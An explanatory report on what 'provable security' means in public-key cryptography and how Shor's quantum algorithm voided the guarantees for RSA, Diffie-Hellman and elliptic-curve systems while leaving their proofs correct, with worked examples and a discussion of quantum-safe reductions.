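# The post-quantum migration as a precedent: what happens to security guarantees when the attacker grows stronger

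## What does it mean to call a cryptosystem "proven secure"?

In public-key cryptography, each user holds two linked keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. The holder of the secret key can also compute a digital signature on a document, which anyone with the public key can check. In 1978, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman presented RSA, now known by their initials, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. RSA was attractive because two people no longer needed a courier to bring them a shared secret before they could write to each other. Browsers now use public-key cryptography to open encrypted connections to websites, and phones use it to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

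The public key determines the secret key, so an attacker could in principle always compute one from the other. The user is protected by how much work that takes. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can compute the secret key. Nobody has found a fast way to factor N on an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

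Cryptographers often call a system of this kind "provably secure". They have proved that if a certain mathematical problem is hard, then no attacker of a certain kind can break the system in a certain sense. In this report, a guarantee is a claim that a system keeps a stated property against every attacker in a stated class, given stated assumptions. A full statement of a guarantee includes a definition of a break, an adversary class (the set of attackers the guarantee covers), a hardness assumption (the unproved belief that some problem has no efficient solution) and parameters such as key length. A proof called a reduction connects these parts.

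### What counts as a break

The obvious definitions of security are bad ones, and Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, goes through several. One requires that no attacker can work out the secret key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition. Another requires that no attacker can recover the whole message, which allows a scheme that encrypts only the second half. Goldreich draws on real cases in which people built schemes, proved that they met definitions like these, and later saw them broken.

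Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, set the bar much higher. An attacker with limited computing power should be unable to extract any information at all about the message. Cryptographers now usually express this as a security game, a formal contest between an attacker and a referee who runs the system. The standard game for public-key encryption has the name "indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack", and it goes like this:

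1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends in any ciphertexts (encrypted messages) it likes, and the referee decrypts them.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, of anything except that one ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

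Blind guessing wins half the time, so we measure an attacker by its *advantage*, the distance between its chance of winning and 1/2. The system is secure if every attacker in the class has a negligible advantage. Since the attacker picks both messages, it can exploit any information the ciphertext leaks about them. Plain RSA fails this test because it always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, so the attacker can encrypt both candidates with the public key and look for the match. Encryption must be randomized to pass, which is why Goldwasser and Micali titled their paper "Probabilistic Encryption."

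Servers do something close to decrypting an attacker's messages on request, so the free decryptions are less unrealistic than they look. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with RSA, by sending a server doctored ciphertexts and studying its error messages. Damgård points out in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that the attack worked without making any progress on the RSA problem itself.

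Even in this game, the attacker cannot time the decryption, measure the machine's power consumption or pick up its radiation, though real attackers have done such things for decades. The theorem covers only the attacks that the definition allows.

### Attackers with and without limits

A security guarantee can hold even against an attacker with unlimited resources. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon considered an enemy who has unlimited time and manpower and knows exactly how the cipher works, but doesn't have the key. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting a ciphertext does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message.

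Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. If the keys are equally likely, someone who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about which message was sent, and no amount of computing will change that, because both messages fit the 0 equally well. The one-time pad, which Shannon calls the Vernam system, does the same to every symbol of a longer message, using a fresh random piece of key each time.

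Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Any message must be able to turn into any ciphertext that might occur, since otherwise intercepting that ciphertext would rule the message out. A single key turns a given message into only one ciphertext, so there must be at least as many keys as ciphertexts, and there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. In practice, the two sides need a random key as long as all the messages they will ever send, and they must share it securely beforehand and never reuse it. Shannon thought this worthwhile for "correspondence between the highest levels of command" but a burden for large systems. A cipher with a shorter key won't stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are enough to determine the solution to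 the cipher used in newspaper puzzles, which swaps each letter for another.

The pad guarantees only secrecy. Someone who changes the 0 to a 1 in transit turns "yes" into "no", or "no" into "yes", without knowing which.

Public-key cryptography cannot have a guarantee like Shannon's, because an attacker with unlimited time could run the key-generation program on every possible random input until it produced the victim's public key and a matching secret key. Every public-key guarantee therefore assumes a bounded adversary, an attacker with limited computation, knowledge or reach. Goldreich argues that computation is the only limit a designer can defend. Assumptions about strategy are worthless because the attacker acts after the design is finished and will do whatever the designer failed to imagine.

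The usual limit is *probabilistic polynomial time*. The attacker may run any program and may flip coins, but the number of steps can grow only polynomially in the key length n, meaning it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight. With exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, each extra bit of key doubles the number of steps. Subexponential growth lies between the two. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but stays far below 2ⁿ. The best known factoring methods for ordinary computers are subexponential, which is why RSA keys are thousands of bits long. The table uses 2^√n as a simple example of subexponential growth.

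| n | n³ (polynomial) | 2^√n (subexponential) | 2ⁿ (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | about 1,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 400 | 64 million | about 1 million | about 10¹²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

Polynomial time also gives "negligible" its exact meaning: an advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further fixed power. "Eventually" may mean only at large n. In the top row of the table, the subexponential cost is the smallest of the three, and it overtakes n³ only at around n = 850. An asymptotic result describes how cost grows as n gets very large, so it can be true without showing whether the key in a user's phone is secure.

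### A reduction from start to finish

A reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve the hard problem. One of the earliest and easiest to follow is in Rabin (1979), *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, which described a system whose public key, like RSA's, contains a product N of two large primes. The sender encrypts a message by squaring it modulo N, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the square by N. (Rabin's formula is x(x + b) for a public number b, but completing the square reduces it to squaring.) The owner, who knows the two primes, decrypts by taking a square root modulo each prime, which is easy, and combining the results. Rabin proved that anyone else who can take these square roots can factor N.

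Take N = 77 and pretend that its factors are a secret. Suppose someone has built a box that takes square roots modulo 77. To factor 77 with it:

1. Pick a random number, say x = 10, and keep it private.
2. Square it. 10² = 100, which leaves remainder 23.
3. Feed 23 to the box. Suppose it returns 45, which is a correct answer, since 45² = 2,025 = 26 × 77 + 23.
4. Compute the greatest common divisor of 45 − 10 = 35 and 77. It is 7, and 77 = 7 × 11.

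This works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides 45² − 10² = (45 − 10)(45 + 10) = 35 × 55. But 77 divides neither 35 nor 55, so each must be divisible by one of 77's two prime factors. Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors finds that factor quickly, even when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

The box could have returned a less useful answer. Modulo 77, the number 23 has four square roots: 10, 67, 45 and 32. The answers 10 and 67 (which is 77 − 10) reveal nothing new, but 45 gives the factor 7 and 32 gives the factor 11. The box received only 23, which is equally likely to have come from any of the four roots, so each try succeeds with probability 1/2 however the box picks its answer. The chance that twenty tries all fail is less than one in a million.

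So breaking the system is almost as hard as factoring, because on average two calls to the box and a little arithmetic yield the factors. Rabin also showed that a box that works for only one ciphertext in a thousand is enough, though factoring with it takes about a thousand times as much computation. He cared about this for commercial reasons, since if even one percent of signatures were easy to forge, a thief could have a computer search for a payment order whose signature was one of them.

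Plain RSA has no known proof of this kind. It raises the message to a different power, chosen so that no two messages give the same ciphertext. A box that undid this would therefore only return the x the user started with. Factoring N is enough to break RSA, but whether breaking RSA requires factoring N was an open question when Rabin wrote, and it still is.

The box in Rabin's argument could simply be a server that decrypts whatever it receives. An attacker who sends it the square of a random number learns the factors half the time. Rabin prevented this attack on signatures by having the signer add a random suffix to the message and hash the result, so nobody else can choose the number whose root the signer will publish. But whether bare squaring is secure depends on the definition. It is as hard to invert as factoring if the attacker holds only the public key, but trivially easy to break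 in the chosen-ciphertext game, where the attacker can also request decryptions.

### How much the assumption can bear

Rabin's theorem leaves the difficulty of factoring an unproven belief. Damgård writes that nobody knows how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the sense cryptography requires. The evidence that a problem is hard is that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed, so the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how many tried and for how long.

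It also helps if the problem is simple. Goldreich prefers assumptions that people can judge directly, and mentions a suggestion by the cryptographer Moni Naor to rank assumptions by how hard it is to check a counterexample. Factoring does well by this measure, because anyone who claims to have factored a number can show the factors, and others can check them by multiplying. Other hard problems in use include discrete logarithms and, more recently, problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

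Many systems rest on much weaker assumptions. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives eleven examples of doubtful assumptions, nearly all of which turned out to be false or weaker than their users had thought. The designers of one encryption scheme invented a new problem about quadratic equations and claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take 2⁸⁰ operations. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private keys for two sets of parameters in 5 and 30 minutes. Another assumption, meant to provide 128 bits of security, was broken in a few seconds. The list does not include factoring. Most of the entries are problems invented for a particular scheme, and few people had attacked them before the scheme appeared. Damgård warns that, in the extreme case, a designer proves that a system is secure by assuming that it is.

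### What "128-bit security" means

A system has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ basic operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need some ten trillion years to finish. For an ordinary cipher with a secret 128-bit key, 2¹²⁸ is the number of possible keys. RSA needs a modulus of about 3,000 bits to reach the same level, because the best known factoring algorithms run in subexponential time. The security level is based on known attacks, so it drops when somebody finds a better one.

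A security proof shows that a system is about as hard to break as the underlying problem is to solve only if the reduction is *tight*. Damgård explains this with a function f: if an attacker can break the system in time T, the reduction solves the hard problem in time f(T). Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ operations. If f(T) is about T, breaking the system also takes about 2⁸⁰. But if f(T) = T², the proof guarantees only that T is at least 2⁴⁰, a number of operations a laptop can do in minutes. The system may be far stronger than that, but the proof doesn't show it. To guarantee 2⁸⁰, the user needs a key large enough that the hard problem takes 2¹⁶⁰ operations.

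An extreme case is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeated squaring modulo N and has a security proof based on factoring. The asymptotic theorem lets the number of bits taken from each squaring grow like log log N, and people took this to justify using 9 bits at a time when N has 768 bits. Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into the two best concrete versions of the theorem. One guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was less than a huge negative number, and the other only against attackers who finish in a minute fraction of a single step.

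The gap between an asymptotic proof and the security of specific parameters can also do harm. MQDSS, a signature scheme with an asymptotic proof, was entered in the US government's competition for new standards with parameters meant to give 128-bit security. In August 2019, Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge its signatures in about 2⁹⁵ operations, more than eight billion times fewer than the intended 2¹²⁸. The attack doesn't contradict the proof, because it still takes exponential time and the proof never covered those specific parameters.

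### The quarrel over the phrase

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes started a long debate about security proofs with *Another look at "provable security"* (2007). They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. By 2019 they were calling "provable security" an oxymoron. They prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because outsiders take a proof to be certain, don't expect to read it, and may stop testing a system that has one.

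In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a rigorous proof for one of the ways in which two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke every implementation. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with x and y coordinates, and then check that nobody has tampered with them. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and had the devices check all of it, but real devices checked only x. An attacker could set both y coordinates to zero, and a quarter of the time the two devices would agree on a key of zero, which the attacker knew. In other cases the proof itself was wrong. The security proof for OAEP, a widely used way of padding messages for RSA, contained a gap that nobody noticed for seven years.

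In reply, Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong" and their attitude reactionary. By his own account, he also objected to the *Journal of Cryptology* running the paper as a technical contribution, and it appeared with a preface that labelled it a position paper. On the substance, he argues that they blame proofs for the faults of definitions. He says the field changed in the early 1980s more in what it chose to prove than in its use of proofs, and that a designer who relies on intuition is betting that it will beat the intuition of an adversary who moves later. But he also dislikes the word "provable", because a claim of security is either established or a conjecture, and the word adds nothing. He agrees, too, that the exact efficiency of a reduction matters and that polynomial time is only a convenient convention, which some of his colleagues have mistaken for the substance of the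 theory.

Damgård's paper, which Aaronson (2007) recommended in *My take on the Koblitz affair*, is still the best place to start for readers who want to understand the dispute. Damgård concedes nearly every limitation that Koblitz and Menezes list but still defends reductions, including loose ones. If the old PKCS#1 standard had come with any efficient reduction from the RSA problem, however loose, Bleichenbacher's attack could not have existed, because the reduction would have turned it into a method for solving the RSA problem. A loose reduction is useless for choosing key sizes, but it rules out shortcuts within the model, and in Damgård's experience designs usually fail because of shortcuts.

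This seems right, and Koblitz and Menezes are closer to it than the tone of the exchange suggests. They accept that proofs eliminate whole categories of attack and help testers see where else to look. They object to the stronger claim, which they quote from Victor Shoup, that a proof leaves the attacker only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". Bluetooth and OAEP are fair evidence against that claim as a description of deployed systems, but not against a correct reduction from a well-studied problem, such as Rabin's. With such a reduction, an attacker who stays within the security definition really does have to solve the underlying problem, but the proof doesn't establish how long factoring will stay hard, or for which attackers.

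## How did Shor's algorithm void guarantees whose proofs were correct?

The polynomial-time attacker in a security proof has to run on some machine, and for a long time few people thought it mattered which. Computer scientists believed that an ordinary computer could imitate any physical device with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a problem that was hard for one machine would be hard for all of them. Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, calls this belief the quantitative Church's thesis. It is a claim about physics, but he wrote that computer scientists had "tended to forget that computation is dependent on the laws of physics". The evidence for the thesis was that every proposed counterexample had failed, but most of those counterexamples relied on classical mechanics, and the universe is quantum mechanical.

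Shor's paper, the full version of work he presented in 1994, gives polynomial-time algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms on a quantum computer. Nobody knew how to build such a machine at the time, but if one was possible, the laws of physics allowed an attacker outside the class that the proofs covered.

### From factors to a period

Shor's algorithm factors a number N indirectly, by finding the period of a sequence. The sequence consists of the remainders when 1, a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N, where a is a number that shares no factor greater than 1 with N. The sequence eventually returns to 1 and then repeats, so its period is the smallest positive r for which aʳ leaves remainder 1.

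Take N = 77 again, with a = 2. The remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 51, 25, 50, 23, 46, 15, 30, 60, 43 and so on, and the first power to bring back the 1 is 2³⁰. So the period is 30, and the factors follow quickly:

1. Halve the period, which gives 15.
2. Compute 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves remainder 43.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of 43 − 1 = 42 and 77, which is 7, and of 43 + 1 = 44 and 77, which is 11.

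Rabin's reduction used the same trick. It needed two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder, and it got the second from a box that took square roots. Here the second number comes from the period. Since 2³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, 43² leaves the same remainder as 1².

Some choices of a fail. With a = 4 the period is 15, which is odd. With a = 10 the period is 6, but 10³ is −1 modulo 77, so the two greatest common divisors are 1 and 77. Shor shows that when N is a product of two different odd primes, a random a works at least half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

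The reduction from factoring to period finding was already known in 1994, and Shor credits it to a 1976 paper by Miller. It didn't help attackers because there is no known fast way to find the period on an ordinary computer. Any single power is easy to compute by repeated squaring, even when the exponent has hundreds of digits. But the period for an RSA key can also have hundreds of digits, and the remainders show no visible pattern until they repeat.

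### How a quantum computer finds the period

A register of n quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition of all 2ⁿ numbers that fit in it. Each number has an amplitude, a complex number that can be pictured as an arrow. Measuring the register produces just one of the numbers, with probability equal to the squared length of its arrow, and wipes out the rest of the superposition. Putting every possible answer into a register and measuring it therefore gives only one answer, chosen at random. The advantage of quantum computing comes from interference, in which quantum operations add arrows together and arrows that point in opposite directions cancel.

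For N = 77 and a = 2, the quantum part goes as follows:

1. Choose a power of two, q, between N² and 2N². Here q = 2¹³ = 8,192. Put a register of 13 qubits into an equal superposition of all exponents x from 0 to 8,191.
2. Compute 2ˣ modulo 77 in a second register. The machine does the arithmetic once, on the whole superposition, and this pairs every x with its remainder.
3. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register.
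4. Measure the first register.

To see what the Fourier transform is for, suppose somebody measured the second register after step 2 and saw 43. The first register would then contain only the exponents that leave a remainder of 43, which are 15, 45, 75 and so on up to 8,175. They are 30 apart, but measuring the register now would produce only one of them, at random. Another run would probably give a different remainder, whose list of exponents starts at a different point, so somebody could learn almost nothing about the spacing from the two results.

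The transform calculates a new amplitude for each number c by taking one arrow for every exponent x on the list, turning it by xc/q of a full circle, and adding the arrows together. If 30c/q is close to a whole number, successive arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up to a long arrow. For other values of c, they point all around the circle and cancel. A different starting point turns every arrow by the same angle, which doesn't change the length of the sum. The measurement is therefore likely to produce a number close to a multiple of 8,192/30 (about 273.07), whatever the starting point was.

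Suppose it produces c = 3,550. Then 3,550/8,192 should be very close to d/r, where r is the period and d is some whole number. An ordinary computer can list the best simple approximations to this fraction using an old method called continued fractions. They are 1/2, 3/7, 10/23, 13/30 and then 881/2,033. The period is smaller than 77, so 13/30 is the last candidate, and r = 30. Because q is larger than N², no other fraction with a denominator below N can be close enough.

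Some runs suggest the wrong period. A measurement of 3,277 would lead to 2/5, which is 12/30 in lowest terms, and suggest a period of 5. That is easy to rule out, since 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 32, not 1. Shor recommends trying small multiples of a failed candidate, or taking the least common multiple of the candidates from two runs.

On 13 qubits, the Fourier transform takes only 13 one-qubit gates and 78 two-qubit gates, and the total grows as the square of the number of qubits. Step 2 takes most of the computation. With fast multiplication, the running time of the whole quantum part grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of digits in N, whereas the best known classical methods take subexponential time.

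Only these four steps need a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can choose a, compute the continued fraction, test the period and take the greatest common divisors. In November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, which would make the quantum steps unnecessary if it ran on ordinary computers. As of 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation that either company had one.

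### Why the other public-key systems fall too

Many systems rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms instead of factoring. In the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, two people agree on a public prime p and a public number g. Each chooses a secret exponent s and publishes gˢ modulo p. Each then raises the other's published number to their own secret exponent, modulo p, which gives them both the same number to use as a shared key. An eavesdropper who could recover either person's s, the discrete logarithm, from the published number could compute the key too.

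Shor's method for this problem uses two exponents. Given g and x = gˢ, the quantum computer evaluates gᵃx⁻ᵇ, which equals gᵃ⁻ˢᵇ. Adding s to a and 1 to b leaves the value unchanged, so the function repeats with a shift of (s, 1), which contains the secret s. Modulo 11, for example, with g = 2 and x = 9, the shift is (6, 1), because 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9. Fourier transforms on the two exponent registers reveal the shift just as they revealed the period of 30.

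Elliptic-curve systems replace multiplication modulo p with a rule for adding points on a curve. The secret key is a number k, and the public key is Q = kP, a fixed point P added to itself k times. The quantum computer evaluates aP + bQ, which equals (a + kb)P. This value stays the same if a falls by k and b rises by 1, so the shift again contains the secret. *How ECC Became the Easiest Quantum Target* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes the attacks on RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves as one algorithm for the "hidden subgroup problem", with a different arithmetic circuit for each. The three systems had seemed to rest on separate assumptions, but against a quantum attacker they all depended on the same one.

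Elliptic curves are the easiest of the three systems to break with Shor's algorithm when all three are equally strong against ordinary computers. For well-chosen curves, nobody has found a classical shortcut like the subexponential methods for factoring, so a 256-bit curve is about as strong against ordinary computers as RSA with a 3,072-bit modulus. But the number of operations in Shor's algorithm depends mainly on the length of the numbers, growing roughly as its cube for both systems. Adding points on a curve takes more operations per bit than multiplying, but the curve's numbers are twelve times shorter, which more than offsets the extra work. In a 2017 comparison cited by PostQuantum.com, breaking the curve took 148 times fewer of the gates that are hardest to run.

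The comparison with RSA-2048, the more common size, is less clear-cut. For a while, RSA-2048 appeared easier to break than a 256-bit curve, because researchers had put more effort into improving the circuits for factoring. More recent estimates suggest that elliptic curves are easier to break here too. Andersen and Greplova (2026), in *Expert commentary*, judge a 256-bit curve easier to break than RSA-2048. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that hypothetical machines of similar size would take three days to break RSA-2048 and at most an hour to break a 256-bit curve.

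### Why longer keys are enough for ordinary ciphers

In a symmetric cipher, both sides hold the same secret key. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which has no known hidden period that would reveal the key. An attacker with a quantum computer can still find the key faster than by trying keys one by one, using a method Grover published in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (1996).

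An example with four possible keys shows how Grover's algorithm works. It starts with an equal superposition, in which each key has amplitude 1/2. A test then checks each key against a known message and its ciphertext, and flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and their average is 1/4. Next, the algorithm reflects every amplitude about the average, so that a value v becomes 1/2 − v. The wrong keys' amplitudes become 0 and the correct key's becomes 1, so a measurement is certain to find the correct key. With more keys, each round adds only a little to the correct key's amplitude, and searching N keys takes about 0.79 × √N rounds.

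For AES with a 128-bit key, that means about 2⁶⁴ rounds instead of 2¹²⁸ trials. Doubling the key length brings the number of rounds back to about 2¹²⁸. The designer can rely on this because Zalka proved that no quantum algorithm has a better chance than Grover's of finding the key with the same number of tests (recounted in Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC*). An attacker who wants to do better has to find structure in the cipher to exploit, as Shor did with periods. An AI-assisted proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture recently established more generally that a quantum computer can save exponentially many reads of its input only when the problem has structure (reported in Swayne, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

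It's doubtful that 128-bit keys need replacing. The rounds of Grover's algorithm must run one after another, and using m machines shortens the search only by a factor of √m. Karagiannis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, assumed that no machine can run more than 2⁶⁴ of its slowest operations in sequence, one of the limits that the US standards agency NIST uses. Under that limit, an attacker would need about 140 million quantum computers to find one AES-128 key, and the total number of resource-intensive gates would rise from about 2⁸² to 2⁹⁵. Karagiannis also checked some improved parallel versions of Grover's search that AI systems had found, and they offered no gain against a single key. *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (2021) estimated that an attack would take a billion quantum computers a million years, and endorsed NIST's view that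 users of 128-bit keys do not have to change them. Doubling the key length is an easy precaution, but the case for it is much weaker than the case for replacing RSA.

### What happened to the theorem

Rabin's guarantee is an argument with two premises. The first, the reduction, is that any attacker in the class who can break the system can also factor N. The second, the hardness assumption, is that no attacker in the class can factor N. It follows that no attacker in the class can break the system.

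If the class contains only polynomial-time attackers with ordinary computers, Shor's algorithm doesn't affect the argument. The reduction is a theorem, and the assumption that these attackers can't factor N efficiently is still unproven but plausible. If the class also includes attackers with quantum computers, the reduction still holds, because Rabin's method uses only the attacker's answers and doesn't depend on how they are computed. But the assumption is now false, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion is also false, because anyone who has factored N can decrypt exactly as the owner does.

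So Rabin's paper contains no error. Its theorem still holds for attackers with ordinary computers, but it doesn't help a user whose attacker has a large quantum computer, and users can't choose their attackers.

A reduction shows that either nobody can break the system, or whoever does has found a new algorithm for a problem that mathematicians care about. *Constructive Post-Quantum Reductions* (Bitansky, Brakerski and Kalai, 2022) calls this the "win-win principle". Shor's algorithm is a win of the second kind, a mathematical advance that threatens the security of RSA keys.

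### Attackers that cannot be rewound

Song (2014) warned in *A Note on Quantum Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* that it is not enough to keep the proofs and replace factoring with a problem that quantum computers are not known to solve, such as a lattice problem. He complained that papers often based a scheme on a quantum-resistant problem, proved it secure against classical attackers, and then claimed quantum security without further justification. Such a proof can fail against a quantum attacker because it relies on a reduction, a procedure that uses the attacker to solve the hard problem, and some reductions perform operations on the attacker that are impossible on a quantum computer.

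The best-known example comes from zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson designed one for two graphs, G₀ and G₁, which are networks of labelled points joined by lines. The prover knows how to relabel G₁'s points to turn it into G₀, and wants to show that such a relabelling exists without revealing it.

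1. The prover relabels G₀ at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks for a relabelling that turns either G₀ or G₁ into H.
3. The prover sends the relabelling, and the verifier checks it.

If the two graphs didn't match, H could match at most one of them, so a cheating prover would fail at least half the time. Repeating the protocol makes the chance of successful cheating as small as the verifier likes.

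To show that the verifier learns nothing, the security proof describes a simulator, a program that can produce the same conversation without knowing the secret. The simulator guesses which graph the verifier will ask about and makes H from that graph. If the guess is wrong, it returns the verifier to its earlier state and tries again. It needs two attempts on average. A verifier could therefore have produced the conversation on its own, so the real conversation gave it no new information.

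Rewinding means returning the attacker to an earlier state. For an ordinary program, this only requires a saved copy of the memory. *Zero-knowledge against quantum attacks* (Watrous, 2005) explains that a quantum verifier may hold a quantum state that the simulator cannot copy, and that measurements, including the check of whether the guess was right, cannot in general be undone. Van de Graaf had pointed out the difficulty in 1997, and for years nobody knew whether the protocol was insecure or merely lacked a proof.

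Watrous found a proof that required no change to the protocol. H looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the simulator's guess is right exactly half the time, whatever state the verifier is in. Checking the guess therefore reveals nothing about that state, and a suitable quantum operation can reverse a failed attempt.

Other protocols were harder to rescue. A verifier may also want to know that the prover has the secret. The classical argument again relies on rewinding the prover, which means getting an answer to one question, going back, and getting an answer to the other. In the graph protocol, the two answers together give the secret relabelling, so a prover who can answer whichever question is asked must have enough information to work it out.

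A quantum prover might be able to answer either question without being able to answer both. *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh, 2014) constructs protocols in which this happens. The cheating prover holds a superposition of all acceptable question-and-answer pairs. When the question arrives, the prover uses a version of Grover's search to turn the superposition into a pair that begins with that question, then sends the answer, which the verifier accepts. This uses up the superposition, so the prover cannot get a second answer from it and never has the secret.

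Ambainis and colleagues note that their attack doesn't break any real scheme, because it is relative to an oracle, meaning that the parties have access to certain artificial black boxes. But a proof that uses the standard techniques would also hold when the parties have such black boxes, so the attack shows that those techniques cannot prove security for this kind of protocol in general. A proof needs an extra condition or a new technique.

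Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, introduced a technique that lets a reduction get any number of accepted answers from a quantum attacker, where earlier methods had allowed only a constant number. *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (2021) showed how to extract information from an attacker without disturbing its state. It also settled whether a related protocol for proving that two graphs do *not* match is secure, a question Ambainis and colleagues had listed as open.

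A reduction can fail against a quantum attacker even without rewinding, because it may call the attacker many times, and the attacker may depend on a state that the first call destroys. The usual fix is to assume that the attacker starts with many copies of the state. Bitansky and colleagues object that nobody may know how to make the copies, in which case an attack on the system no longer gives an algorithm for the hard problem. They show how to convert a large class of reductions to work without the extra copies, provided that the attacker's task has few possible answers, such as yes or no, and that the reduction fixes its questions in advance. Under a further assumption, they also show that no general conversion exists when there are very many possible answers. Rabin's reduction avoids this problem because a single successful call can be enough.

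### Hash functions in superposition

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Many practical schemes have proofs only in the *random oracle model*, which replaces the hash function with a truly random function that everyone, including the attacker, can evaluate only by querying an oracle. In the proof, the reduction acts as the oracle, so it can see the attacker's queries and choose the answers, as long as they look random.

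In a typical proof for a signature scheme, the reduction puts an instance of the hard problem in its answer to one randomly chosen query. If the attacker makes q queries, the forged signature has a 1/q chance of using that answer, in which case the forgery solves the problem.

But real hash functions are public programs, and a quantum attacker can run one on a superposition of every possible message at once. In *Random Oracles in a Quantum World*, Boneh, Dagdelen and colleagues (2010) argued that the model must therefore let the attacker send queries in superposition too. The proof above then fails, because a single query can involve exponentially many messages and hiding the problem in one answer achieves little. The reduction also can't read the queries without disturbing them, and the security proof for OAEP, the RSA padding method, depends on reading them. To show that the two models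 really differ, Boneh and colleagues built a protocol that is secure against an attacker limited to ordinary queries but insecure against one that can send superpositions. The example is contrived, and it relies on the quantum advantage in finding two messages with the same hash.

They also showed that some proofs carry over to quantum attackers. If a reduction answers each query by a fixed rule, regardless of earlier queries, it can apply that rule to a superposition as easily as to a single message. An important family of lattice signatures has a proof of this kind.

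The Fiat-Shamir method was harder to prove secure against superposition queries. It turns an interactive proof into a signature by replacing the verifier's random question with a hash of the prover's first message and the document. ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum signature standard, uses it. *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World* (Dagdelen, Fischlin and Gagliardoni, 2013) gave reasons to think that no ordinary kind of security proof would work for it against such queries. But the result assumed that the reduction never measures a query, because measuring one would disturb the attacker.

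Six years later, *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2019) showed that measuring one query does less damage than people had feared. The reduction picks one of the attacker's queries at random, measures it, and from about that point on gives a new answer for the message it found. The attacker still succeeds often enough for the proof to work, though its probability of success can fall by a factor of about 4q², where q is the number of queries. That loss is acceptable asymptotically, but it makes this reduction, like other loose ones, of little use for choosing key sizes. For example, an attacker who computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and always forges a signature succeeds with a probability of only about 2⁻¹²² after the reduction.

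Don and colleagues expected typical post-quantum schemes to remain secure against quantum attackers even without proofs, and they saw the missing proofs as a problem with the proofs rather than the schemes. The repairs so far support this view. Shor's algorithm is a practical attack for anyone with the necessary quantum computer, while the failures of rewinding and of the random oracle model mostly left people not knowing whether a scheme was secure.

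### Which parts of the guarantee survived

The adversary class had to be replaced. Designers of new systems now assume that the attacker can run any polynomial-time quantum computation. Like the old assumption, this one could be wrong about what physics allows an attacker to compute.

Shor's algorithm broke the hardness assumptions about factoring and discrete logarithms, and changing the parameters could not restore them. With simple arithmetic, decrypting an RSA message and running Shor's algorithm both take about n³ steps for an n-bit key. Doubling the key length multiplies both by about eight, so longer keys slow the user about as much as the attacker. With AES, going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key increases the number of rounds of encryption from 10 to 14 but multiplies the length of Grover's search by 2⁶⁴. Larger parameters are a good defence only when they increase the attacker's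 work much more than the user's.

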